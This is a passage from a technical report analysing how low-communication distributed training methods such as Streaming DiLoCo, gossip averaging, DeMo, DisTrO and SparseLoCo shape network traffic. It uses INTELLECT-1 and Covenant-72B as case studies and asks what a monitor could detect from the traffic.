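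| | Streaming DiLoCo | 11.05 TB | 2.45 | 54.2 | 71.4 | 41.9 |

The models perform almost equally well. The clearest difference is on ARC-Easy, where Streaming DiLoCo scores about two points lower at two of the three budgets. But scores on this test vary by similar amounts across the paper's other runs, without a clear pattern.

Synchronizing less often cut traffic by a factor of 100, and quantization cut it by another factor of 4, for a total reduction of 400 times. The published traffic totals are probably in terabits rather than terabytes, so reading them as terabytes would overstate the traffic eightfold. Douillard and colleagues put the shortest streaming run at 0.88 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second, which can carry only about 0.4 TB each way in that time. The 400-fold reduction is the same in either unit, but a monitor who used the published totals to estimate the traffic of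 a real run would expect far too much.

The Streaming DiLoCo paper also reports an eightfold reduction in peak bandwidth compared with DiLoCo, because the model has 24 layers and each fragment has three. This figure leaves out quantization, which makes each message another four times smaller. It also describes the amount of data sent at one time, not the highest rate an instrument would record. On a fast link, a fragment travels at the same speed as a whole model but finishes sooner.

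Two workers is the easiest case for any DiLoCo method. With four workers, loss was 2.73 instead of 2.66 at the smallest budget and 2.47 instead of 2.45 at the largest. Those runs doubled the batch size and halved the number of steps, which may explain part of the gap.

### Simulated bandwidth needs

Douillard and colleagues estimated how fast a link developers would need by simulating the computing and communication time of each layer, ignoring traffic inside a site. They found that models of 1 to 100 billion parameters need roughly 1 to 5 gigabits per second, against 100 to 300 for ordinary training. The simulated values below, in gigabits per second, are the link speeds needed to keep chips busy 95% of the time, and they show how much each change contributes. H = 100 for every method except ordinary training.

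| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Larger models need less bandwidth when synchronized in fragments. A step takes 0.1 seconds for the smallest model and 4.9 seconds for the largest, so the largest has much more time to send each fragment, and the amount of data grows more slowly than the step time. If real systems behave like this, a site's link speed is weak evidence of the size of the model it could help train.

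A mixture-of-experts architecture does not reduce how much data workers send, because they still have to synchronize every parameter. In a simulation of training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed about 4 gigabits per second to keep the chips almost fully busy, while ordinary training needed about 1,000.

### What remains of the rhythm

Douillard and colleagues describe the communication schedule as deterministic and known before training starts. This lets developers' software load each fragment into a chip's memory just before it is needed. It also makes the bursts of traffic regular, though each is smaller than in DiLoCo.

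In the running example, a fragment leaves every 40 seconds, or 2,160 times a day. On a 400-gigabit link, each 1.4 GB message takes about 0.03 seconds. An instrument that records one-second averages would show one second at 1.4 GB/s followed by 39 quiet seconds. One-minute averages would alternate between 23 and 47 MB/s, because each minute contains one or two bursts, and would look like ordinary background traffic.

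The monitor therefore needs faster instruments than for DiLoCo but a much shorter record. A 900-second record would include 22 or 23 bursts.

On a busy link, other traffic could easily hide a 1.4 GB burst. A monitor who suspects a 40-second cycle can cut the record into 40-second pieces and average them, so that the bursts line up and unrelated traffic tends to cancel out. Random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of pieces, so averaging over a full day makes them about 46 times smaller. This assumes that all steps take exactly the same time. If they ran just 0.1% slower than assumed, the bursts would slip by 86 seconds over the day, more than two full cycles, and the monitor would have to track the drift or use shorter records.

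Slower links make the periodic bursts of traffic even less distinct. At 1.1 gigabits per second, each message would take the full 10 seconds that a one-step overlap allows. With an overlap of four steps, which is within the recommended limit, each transfer could last until the next begins. The link would then carry a constant 35 MB/s, with no bursts to detect.

Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, stretched the overlap to the whole synchronization interval. Each worker sends its pseudo-gradient and starts the next round immediately. By the end of that round, the other workers' results have arrived, one round late. The worker then combines them with its own newest pseudo-gradient:

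average = (own pseudo-gradient from this round + the others' from the previous round) / number of workers

Using fresh local information lowers loss substantially. On a 500-million-parameter model, applying the late average without it raised loss from 2.67 to 3.01, or to 2.73 with a lower learning rate. The eager version, which uses it, reached 2.69. On Dolma, the eager version's loss was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than in ordinary training at all three budgets.

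In Kale and colleagues' simulation, training a 100-billion-parameter model with Streaming DiLoCo requires a link speed of 0.4 gigabits per second, compared with 471.5 for ordinary training. The traffic formula gives an average of 0.8 for the same run, so the simulated figure may be half the speed actually needed, but ordinary internet providers offer both speeds.

If a run were fully overlapped, a monitor could have only traffic volume and direction as evidence. In the running example, each worker would send and receive about 3 TB a day at a nearly constant rate. A balanced flow between the same sites for weeks would still be unusual, but weaker evidence than a repeating burst.

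### Gossip instead of full synchronization

Streaming DiLoCo still needs every worker to take part in every exchange, and according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), it keeps them in lockstep. Other researchers have relaxed the requirement that all workers end a round with the same parameters. Their methods use gossip, in which each worker averages its model with one or a few others and information spreads through the group over many rounds.

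Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research combine gossip with a full average that runs in the background. While the workers train, they average their parameters from the end of the previous round. When the round ends, each worker may also exchange its new pseudo-gradient with one randomly chosen partner, and it waits only for this exchange.

The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with eight workers and H = 100. The last column comes from a simulation of links at 200 megabits per second.

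| Method | Exchange that makes workers wait | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Time chips are busy (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All workers, every step | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | All workers, every 100 steps | 15.52 | 53% |
| Background average plus a partner | One partner, every 100 steps | 15.60 | 66% |
| Background average only | None | 15.91 | 100% |

A simplified analysis explains why the model tolerates this. Suppose ρ₁ is the share of the workers' disagreement that remains after the background average, and ρ₂ the share that remains after the exchange with a partner, so 0 means full agreement and 1 means no averaging. The upper limit on disagreement during training is then proportional to

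H × (1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁))

DiLoCo's limit is proportional to H alone. With only a full background average, ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 1, so the limit doubles. Without any background average, ρ₁ = 1, and the limit becomes infinite unless all workers synchronize fully at the end of the round.

This method changes the timing of the traffic much more than the volume. Koneputugodage and colleagues send numbers at full precision, and the partner exchange adds to the total. At 200 megabits per second, the background average takes about as long as 90 training steps, so with H = 100 it would occupy the link roughly 90% of the time. In their simulation, DiLoCo alternates between training and long transfers on the same link.

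Methods that never average across all workers also change where traffic goes from round to round. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) let each worker exchange with one or two random partners every 30 steps. For a 551-million-parameter model with eight workers, two partners matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64 and one partner gave 2.67. With 16 workers, two partners gave 2.72 and one gave 2.81, against 2.67 for DiLoCo, so the loss gap between gossip and DiLoCo widens as the group grows.

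With eight workers and one partner per round, a monitor on the link between two particular workers would detect a burst once in seven rounds on average. The gaps between bursts would look random, but each would be close to a whole number of rounds. A monitor with access to all the links would soon identify the group. After 20 rounds, which take 100 minutes at 10 seconds per step, about 95% of the possible pairs would have exchanged data.

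*NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) also pairs workers at random, and the pairs exchange data every 50 steps. In a speed test with 32 workers on links of 100 megabits per second, a NoLoCo step took 15 seconds on average, including communication, compared with 62 seconds for DiLoCo. Models of up to 6.8 billion parameters trained with NoLoCo usually ended with slightly lower perplexity than those trained with DiLoCo.

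However, NoLoCo also sends activations along random routes through different copies of the model at every step. When Koneputugodage and colleagues trained without this routing, training either diverged or ended at a perplexity of 22.65, compared with 18.65 for DiLoCo. They suspect that the routing matters, though they also blame NoLoCo's outer optimizer. If the method needs random routing, it replaces rare exchanges among all workers with frequent smaller ones, and a monitor between the copies would detect traffic at every step.

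### Schedules that follow other work

A fixed interval is also inconvenient when the same machines answer users' requests, because an exchange can slow down the answers. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) let the software wait for a quiet moment in the inference traffic. It can synchronize once 128 steps have passed since the last exchange, and must do so by 512.

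The test used a 135-million-parameter model on one server with eight chips, where each exchange disturbed other work for about eight seconds. With a version that forecast the number of incoming requests, 5.09% of answers were late, compared with 6.54% when the same number of exchanges came at random times. In short runs, moving the exchanges made no noticeable difference to the training loss.

With the running example's 10-second steps, the gaps would range from 21 to 85 minutes. A monitor looking for a fixed period could miss the pattern. But the exchanges would tend to coincide with lulls in inference, and someone who could measure the two kinds of traffic separately could test for this.

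*AsyncMesh* (2026) describes sparse parameter averaging, in which workers instead average a small random subset of their parameters, for example 5%, after each update. Beton, Reed and colleagues found in *Improving the Efficiency of Distributed Training Using Sparse Parameter Averaging* (2025) that adding this to DiLoCo allowed a synchronization interval 100 times longer, because the workers' copies of the model no longer drift as far apart.

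In the running example, 5% of the parameters at two bytes each is 7 GB per step, or 700 MB/s on average. Koneputugodage and colleagues mention a share of 0.05%, which would average only 7 MB/s, less than Streaming DiLoCo's average. In both cases the bursts would come every 10 seconds, as in ordinary training.

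## DisTrO and DeMo: sending compressed updates at every step

Workers can also exchange data at every step but make each message much smaller, as in DeMo (Decoupled Momentum) and DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet). Both methods come from Nous Research, a company that develops open-source AI models. In the traffic formula, they leave H at 1 and reduce s, the bytes sent per parameter, from 2 to a few hundredths or less.

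### Three ways to shrink a gradient

Suppose a worker's gradient has four entries, (0.81, −0.07, 0.12, −0.64), stored at 16 bits each.

Streaming DiLoCo quantizes each entry to four bits, but quantization can go down to a single bit. The worker sends the four signs and the entries' average magnitude, 0.41, and the receiver reconstructs (0.41, −0.41, 0.41, −0.41). In a large layer, sending the average adds almost nothing, so the message is 16 times smaller. Quantization alone can't go much further, because each entry needs at least one bit.

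Top-k sparsification sends only the k largest entries. With k = 2, the receiver gets (0.81, 0, 0, −0.64). The worker also has to send the positions of the entries it kept. If it keeps 32 entries out of 4,096, each position takes 12 bits, and the whole message is 73 times smaller than the original.

Low-rank approximation compresses a layer's gradient, which is a table of numbers, by using patterns across its rows. For example, a table with the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9) can be reproduced by multiplying the column (2, 1, 3) by the row (1, 2, 3), so six numbers replace nine. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, one column and one row replace 16.8 million numbers with 8,192. Real gradients fit such a pattern only roughly, so a worker sends several column-row pairs, and the number of pairs is the rank. *PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) trained a small language model this way.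 Rank 4 reduced the data sent by a factor of 120 and matched the uncompressed perplexity of 91. Rank 1 reduced it by a factor of 310, but perplexity rose to 102.

The choice of method also determines how traffic grows with the number of workers. In PowerSGD, all workers multiply their gradients by the same narrow table, so the network can add up the results on the way, as in an ordinary all-reduce. In top-k, each worker picks different positions, which makes the messages harder to add up. Workers therefore usually run an all-gather, in which each worker receives every other worker's message. When Vogels and colleagues tested top-k on 16 chips with a 10-gigabit network, it cut the data sent by a factor of 128 but lengthened each step from 312 to 411 milliseconds.

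### Error feedback

Compression loses information, and the resulting errors can be systematic. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one parameter, whose gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is +0.25, so training should lower the parameter. But a worker that sends only the gradient's sign sends about three minuses for every plus, so the parameter goes up on average.

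Error feedback fixes this by storing what the compression left out and adding it to the next gradient before compressing again. Suppose a worker computes the gradient (5, 2) at every step and can send only one number each time.

| Step | Gradient plus leftovers | Sent | Kept for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | 5, for the first parameter | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 5, for the first parameter | (0, 4) |
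| 3 | (5, 6) | 6, for the second parameter | (5, 0) |
| 4 | (10, 2) | 10, for the first parameter | (0, 2) |

The four gradients add up to (20, 8), and with error feedback the worker has sent (20, 6), so only 2 remains unsent. Without error feedback, the worker would send 5 for the first parameter every time, and the second parameter would never change.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with error feedback, plain gradient descent eventually learns as fast as it would without compression, provided the error surface is smooth. This works because all the information still arrives, though late, and a slightly old gradient is still useful on a smooth surface. With stronger compression, the slowdown takes longer to become negligible.

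Error feedback can make a large difference in practice. Vogels and colleagues trained an image classifier with two kinds of rank-2 compression. The version with error feedback reached 94.4% accuracy, about the same as uncompressed training, while the version without it, which used random approximations that are correct on average, reached 75.9%.

### How DeMo works

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, combine top-k sparsification with error feedback, but they compress momentum, the running total of past gradients, instead of the gradient itself. At each step:

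1. Each worker computes its own gradient G and adds it to its own momentum: M ← 0.999 M + G. The workers do not average their gradients.
2. The worker cuts M into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns of different frequencies.
3. It picks the k strongest waves in each block, for example 8 or 32.
4. It subtracts those waves, or a fixed fraction of them, from M. The rest stays in M for later steps.
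5. It sends the strengths and positions of the chosen waves, and collects the same from all other workers.
6. It averages the messages, converts the waves back into ordinary numbers, and moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the result.

All workers apply the same update, so their models stay in sync while their momentum differs. The fourth step provides error feedback and needs no extra memory, because M also stores what has not been sent. When Peng and colleagues did not subtract the sent part from M, workers kept sending nearly the same waves and the model learned poorly. Subtracting only a fifth of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

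JPEG compresses images with the same transform. Applied to (4, 3, 2, 1), it gives (5, 2.23, 0, 0.16). Keeping the two largest values and converting back gives (3.96, 3.10, 1.90, 1.04), while keeping the two largest of the original numbers would give (4, 3, 0, 0).

Gradients are not smooth like photographs, though, so the comparison with JPEG probably explains less than it seems to. Peng and colleagues got marginally better results with random patterns than with waves, and worse results when they applied top-k directly, with no transform. The transform seems to help because each pattern covers the whole block, so even a short message adjusts all 4,096 parameters a little. The waves' advantage over random patterns is that they take less computation.

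### Published measurements

Peng and colleagues trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 chips. The table gives results for the larger model, with the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests used for Streaming DiLoCo.

| Method | Sent per step by each chip | Reduction | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 2,417 MB | 1× | 43 | 51 | 68 |
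| DeMo, k = 32 | 110 MB | 22× | 48 | 55 | 70 |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 44× | 47 | 53 | 70 |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 28 MB | 88× | 47 | 52 | 69 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 351× | 44 | 51 | 69 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 702× | 41 | 52 | 69 |

For the smaller model, setting k = 8 cut the data sent from 637 MB to 7.5 MB, a factor of 85, with no loss of accuracy.

With k = 32, a worker sends one number in 128, but the message is only 22 times smaller in bytes. The published sizes come to about 12 bytes per wave, although a wave's position within its block needs only 12 bits. A more compact format could therefore make the messages several times smaller without changing the training method, so a monitor shouldn't treat the published sizes as a lower limit.

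DeMo's apparent advantage over AdamW comes from a comparison that used recommended settings. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW extensively in a shorter test on the 300-million-parameter model, DeMo did worse than AdamW for the same number of steps. DeMo still beat PowerSGD, and it beat DiLoCo when both methods reduced received data by similar amounts.

Other groups' results are mixed. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. Its loss was 2.69 with AdamW, 2.76 with DiLoCo at H = 15, and 2.83 with DeMo sending 10 MB per step. DeMo's perplexity was therefore about 15% higher than AdamW's. Sending four times as much data made DeMo's loss slightly worse, at 2.86, which suggests that its settings were not ideal. Sarfi and colleagues were also presenting a rival method,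 SparseLoCo, which combines top-k compression with DiLoCo's long intervals.

*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with a version of DeMo adapted to models too large for one chip. The chips in each machine share a copy of the model, and DeMo compresses only the traffic between machines. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained for 10,000 steps on two machines, the best DeMo version reached a lower training loss than AdamW. On 64 machines, it nearly matched AdamW's loss but ran much slower, which the paper attributes to the all-gather.

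Together, these tests support DeMo as a workable method for training models of about a billion parameters, though the resulting models are somewhat worse than those from well-tuned ordinary training. The tests provide little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### From DeMo to DisTrO

DisTrO is the wider family of optimizers that Nous Research built on DeMo. The company announced DisTrO in August 2024, before publishing the DeMo paper in December. Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO*, which reproduces the company's project page, lists that paper as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO".

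The measurements come from Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens with 32 chips, each holding a full copy of the model. The report gives the results but not the algorithm.

| | Ordinary training | DisTrO |
|---|---|---|
| Received by each chip per step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Final loss | 2.449 | 2.373 |
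| Training time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

The report measures its 857-fold reduction against an unusually high baseline of 74.4 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 2.4 GB, and the baseline is exactly 31 times that, as if each chip had received a complete gradient from each of the 31 other chips. A ring all-reduce would have delivered about 4.65 GB to each chip. Compared with that, DisTrO reduced received traffic by a factor of about 54. The 857-fold figure is correct for the size of a single message, which fell from 2.4 GB to 2.8 MB.

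The same report's abstract claims a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", but the reduction measured in this experiment is just under three orders of magnitude. The report also mentions preliminary tests with reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning, but gives no results for them.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, a post about its training network, states that DisTrO messages grow more slowly than the model does, which matters for predicting the traffic of large runs. The DeMo measurements don't show this. The larger model had 3.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its messages were also 3.7 times as large at the same k. Messages would grow more slowly than the model only if larger models tolerated a smaller k, which the DisTrO report offers as a hypothesis.

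### Psyche and Consilience

In December 2024, Nous Research began showing a larger training run live on its website. According to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*, the company was pre-training a 15-billion-parameter model on machines spread across the internet.

The company then built Psyche, a network that lets owners of chips in different places join a training run. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and assigns the data. The updates travel over encrypted connections, about 90% of them directly between participants. Nous Research also changed DeMo so that workers send their messages while computing the next step, and can make them more than three times smaller by sending only the sign of each wave.

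The first large run on Psyche was Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters that was meant to be trained on 20 trillion tokens. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called the run the largest distributed pre-training run ever, by model and dataset size, and moved on to a series of smaller experiments. The main checkpoint on the Psyche Foundation's download page dates from August 2025. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Consilience was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the planned amount.

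They also ran seven tests on the model. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers, and on all seven tests it did worse than INTELLECT-1, a model a quarter of its size that Prime Intellect trained over the internet with DiLoCo. These results don't show that DisTrO fails at 40 billion parameters, because Nous Research had deliberately left out the usual final phase on selected high-quality text and stopped far short of the planned amount of data. The effect of compression is unknown because no one trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. Consilience does show that a run of this size can proceed for months over internet connections.

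Nous Research later made a direct comparison by training Hermes 4.3 twice from an existing 36-billion-parameter model, once in a single cluster with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. The company reports that 24 Psyche nodes in several data centers processed 144,000 tokens per second, that communication caused no delay, and that the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. These results are the strongest evidence for DisTrO at scale, but they concern post-training, which adjusts a finished model and uses far less data than training from scratch. The company's announcements about Consilience and Hermes do not give the number of bytes sent per step.

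These runs are also small compared with those of leading developers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) ranked Consilience among the largest internet training runs at the time, all of which used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models.

### Less volume, the same beat

With the 85-fold reduction from the DeMo paper, each worker in the running example produces a 1.65 GB message every 10 seconds, compared with 140 GB in ordinary training. Sending one copy of each message takes an average of 165 MB/s, about six times the rate for DiLoCo at H = 500.

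That average is lower than the traffic a monitor would measure, because each worker must receive every other worker's message. The last two columns of the table below show average received traffic, assuming a ring all-reduce for ordinary training and DiLoCo and an all-gather for DeMo and DisTrO.

| Method | Message size | Time between messages | Received, 8 workers | Received, 32 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
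| Ordinary training | 140 GB | 10 seconds | 24.5 GB/s | 27 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 140 GB | 83 minutes | 49 MB/s | 54 MB/s |
| DeMo, 85 times smaller | 1.65 GB | 10 seconds | 1.2 GB/s | 5.1 GB/s |
| DisTrO, 857 times smaller | 163 MB | 10 seconds | 114 MB/s | 506 MB/s |

With p workers and messages c times smaller than the gradient, each worker receives (p − 1)/c gradients' worth of data per step, compared with 2(p − 1)/p in a ring all-reduce. The two are equal when p = 2c, so with more than 170 workers, each would receive more data using DeMo at 85-fold compression than in ordinary training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that received data grows with the number of workers and intend DeMo for a small number of data centers, each of which trains in the ordinary way internally and acts as one large worker.

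A monitor who counts bytes can detect DeMo more easily than DiLoCo, at least at the compression ratios in the paper. Even at DisTrO's ratio, a worker in a group of eight receives over a hundred times as much data as Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a rack doing inference. But both ratios come from models at least 58 times smaller than the one in the example, and sending only signs would lower all these figures.

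The balance between uploads and downloads depends on how the messages travel. If workers send them directly to each other, each worker uploads as much as it downloads. If a server distributes them, each worker uploads one message and downloads many, so the traffic looks more like an ordinary download. A server can also do the averaging, as in the DeMo paper's pseudocode, and return one sign per parameter. In the running example, each worker would then download 8.75 GB per step, regardless of the number of workers.

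Workers exchange updates on the same schedule as in ordinary training. The running example has 8,640 exchanges a day, compared with 17 for DiLoCo at H = 500, so a 900-second record of the example would contain 90 exchanges. Because k is fixed, the messages should also be almost the same size throughout the run, whatever text the workers are processing. An instrument that records one-second averages could detect this regular pattern within minutes, but one-minute averages would hide it, as they do in ordinary training.

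A slow link can also hide the beat. With eight workers and 85-fold compression, each worker receives 11.5 GB per step. A 10-gigabit link takes 9.2 seconds to carry that, so it is idle for less than a second before the next exchange. Workers on Psyche can keep computing during the transfer, so they don't need a faster link. At DisTrO's compression ratio, the same link would be busy for only 0.9 seconds in every 10, and the beat would be clear.

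Sending complete copies of the model adds traffic that DeMo does not reduce. Psyche divides a run into stretches of, for example, 500 steps. After each stretch, some participants upload the current model, and new participants download it before they start. In the running example, this would add a one-way transfer of 140 GB about every 83 minutes.

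## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training over the public internet

Training of Consilience stopped far short of the planned amount of data, but two other teams have completed large pre-training runs over the public internet. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 using DiLoCo. Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B in March 2026. Its training combined DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronizations with compression like DeMo's. Both teams published enough detail to calculate how much data each site sent and received.

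### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took 42 days to train on 1 trillion tokens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run with up to 14 workers at a time, each a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Thirty companies and individuals lent the machines, which were in up to eight data centers in five countries on three continents. Machines joined and left during the run.

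The workers used DiLoCo with H = 100, so they trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. They then averaged their pseudo-gradients in a ring all-reduce, sending each entry as an 8-bit number and, as in Streaming DiLoCo, adding the entries at 32 bits.

Jaghouar and colleagues report a 400-fold reduction in communication. A factor of 100 comes from the interval between synchronizations, and a factor of 4 comes from sending 8-bit values instead of 32-bit ones. Compared with the 16-bit gradients in the running example, the reduction is 200-fold.

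The length of an exchange depended mostly on distance. The last column shows how much of the chips' theoretical speed went into training.

| Location of the workers | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing | Share of theoretical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges, for comparison | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
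| North America, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The same report gives averages of about 2 minutes within the United States and 10 minutes worldwide. These are higher than the medians, probably because some exchanges took up to twice as long as usual.

At one byte per parameter, a pseudo-gradient for this model is 10 GB. In a ring of 14 workers, each sends and receives 1.86 times that, or 18.6 GB. Over 469 seconds, that averages about 320 megabits per second, which is plausible for links that ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. Over the whole 46-minute cycle, the average is only about 54 megabits per second in each direction.

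Even between exchanges, each machine sent a short "heartbeat" message every two seconds, and the software dropped any machine whose heartbeats stopped for six seconds. Another program kept measuring link speeds so that it could arrange the ring to avoid the slowest links. A monitor at one site could therefore have recorded small, regular messages as well as a burst of traffic about every 46 minutes.

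All this traffic went through Tailscale, a service that encrypts connections between machines. Jaghouar and colleagues believe that Tailscale routed some of it through its own infrastructure. An observer of those connections might have seen Tailscale's addresses instead of the other workers' addresses.

The finished model was unremarkable for its size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 35.1% for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 46.9% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Both Llama models are from 2023 and were trained on the same number of tokens as this one. The three models used different data, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the shortfall came from DiLoCo.

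### How SparseLoCo works

A model seven times larger would have needed messages seven times larger under the same scheme. Lidin and colleagues avoided this by training Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo, which sends only a small selection of each pseudo-gradient. One round goes as follows:

1. All workers start with the same parameters, θ, and each takes 30 inner steps with AdamW.
2. Each worker computes its pseudo-gradient, Δ, and adds 95% of e, its store of everything that earlier messages left out: m = Δ + 0.95 e.
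3. It divides m into blocks of 4,096 entries and selects the 64 largest in each block, ignoring their signs.
4. It rounds each selected entry to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and adds a 12-bit number for the entry's position in the block.
5. It sends the result and subtracts what it sent from m. The remainder becomes the new e.
6. Every worker collects the messages, averages them and subtracts the average from θ.

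The fifth step is error feedback, as in DeMo. It also covers rounding errors, so if a worker sends 0.5 for an entry of 0.6, it adds the missing 0.1 to the store. SparseLoCo selects entries directly, without DeMo's cosine transform, and does not use DiLoCo's outer momentum.

The published compression ratio of 146 follows from these settings. A compressed block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, while its 4,096 entries would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. Compared with 16-bit entries, the ratio is 73. Because workers also exchange data only every 30 steps, each uploads about 2,200 times less than if it sent a full 16-bit gradient at every step.

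In each message, the positions take up six times as much space as the values. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a perfect code would need only 7.36 bits per position, which would make the messages a third smaller, but the codes they tried were too slow to be worthwhile.

### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each worker needed at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. An average of 16.9 workers contributed to each update, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

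INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, so the organizers needed a way to catch workers that made mistakes or cheated. A program called Gauntlet tested a sample of the submissions to see whether they reduced the model's loss. It also checked whether a submission reduced the loss more on the worker's assigned data than on other data. If it didn't, it had probably been copied. Gauntlet selected the best submissions each round, and Bittensor, a blockchain network, handled coordination and rewards.

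Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, and K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. The figures are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
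| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 |

Covenant-72B beats Llama 2 70B on two tests and trails it on five, after training on about half as much text. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of SparseLoCo because, as with Consilience, no one trained the same model on the same data in the ordinary way. Covenant-72B also had the benefit of newer web data, and its last 14 billion tokens included instructions, mathematics and code, which may have helped on exam-style questions.

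In the nanochat experiment, a small DiLoCo model fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after fine-tuning. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4% on the same test, so infrequent synchronization does not always cause that failure.

*ImportAI 449*, a March 2026 newsletter issue, described such a model as one that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but looked a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

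### Traffic at each worker

Each of Covenant's workers uploaded its message to a storage account at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, instead of sending it directly to the other workers, and downloaded their messages from there. A monitor at one site would have seen large transfers to and from a popular cloud service, but not the other workers' addresses. Cloudflare was in a much better position to see the whole group.

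The paper's settings imply a message size of 1.97 GB, although the paper does not state it. A model of 72 billion parameters has about 17.6 million blocks, and each block takes 896 bits. With 20 contributors, a worker has to download 19 messages from the others, or about 37 GB.

These sizes are hard to reconcile with the published timing. Lidin and colleagues report that the communication phase took 70 seconds on average, over links of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 143 seconds and the downloads about 10 minutes. If the speeds were in megabytes per second, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 75, which is close to the reported time. The paper also cites an 8-billion-parameter run with 15 workers and an exchange time of 12 seconds. If that run used the same compression, its timing has the same mismatch.

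The workers therefore probably had download links of around 4 gigabits per second, unless some transfers took place outside the 70 seconds. The amount of data is the same either way, but a monitor's estimate of the peak rate would differ by a factor of eight. The link speed also affects who could take part, since 4 gigabits per second is easy to get in a data center but unusual in a home.

The table compares INTELLECT-1's largest worldwide configuration to Covenant-72B with all 20 places filled. The amounts of data are calculated from the published settings.

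| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | 7.8 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 83% | 94.5% |
| Sent by each worker per exchange | 18.6 GB | 2 GB |
| Received by each worker per exchange | 18.6 GB | 37 GB |
| Average rate sent | 6.8 MB/s | 1.6 MB/s |
| Average rate received | 6.8 MB/s | 29 MB/s |
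| Exchanges per day | 31 | 68 |

Each node in INTELLECT-1's ring uploaded as much as it downloaded, while a Covenant-72B worker downloaded about 19 times as much as it uploaded. The Covenant worker's traffic was therefore more like that of an ordinary internet user.

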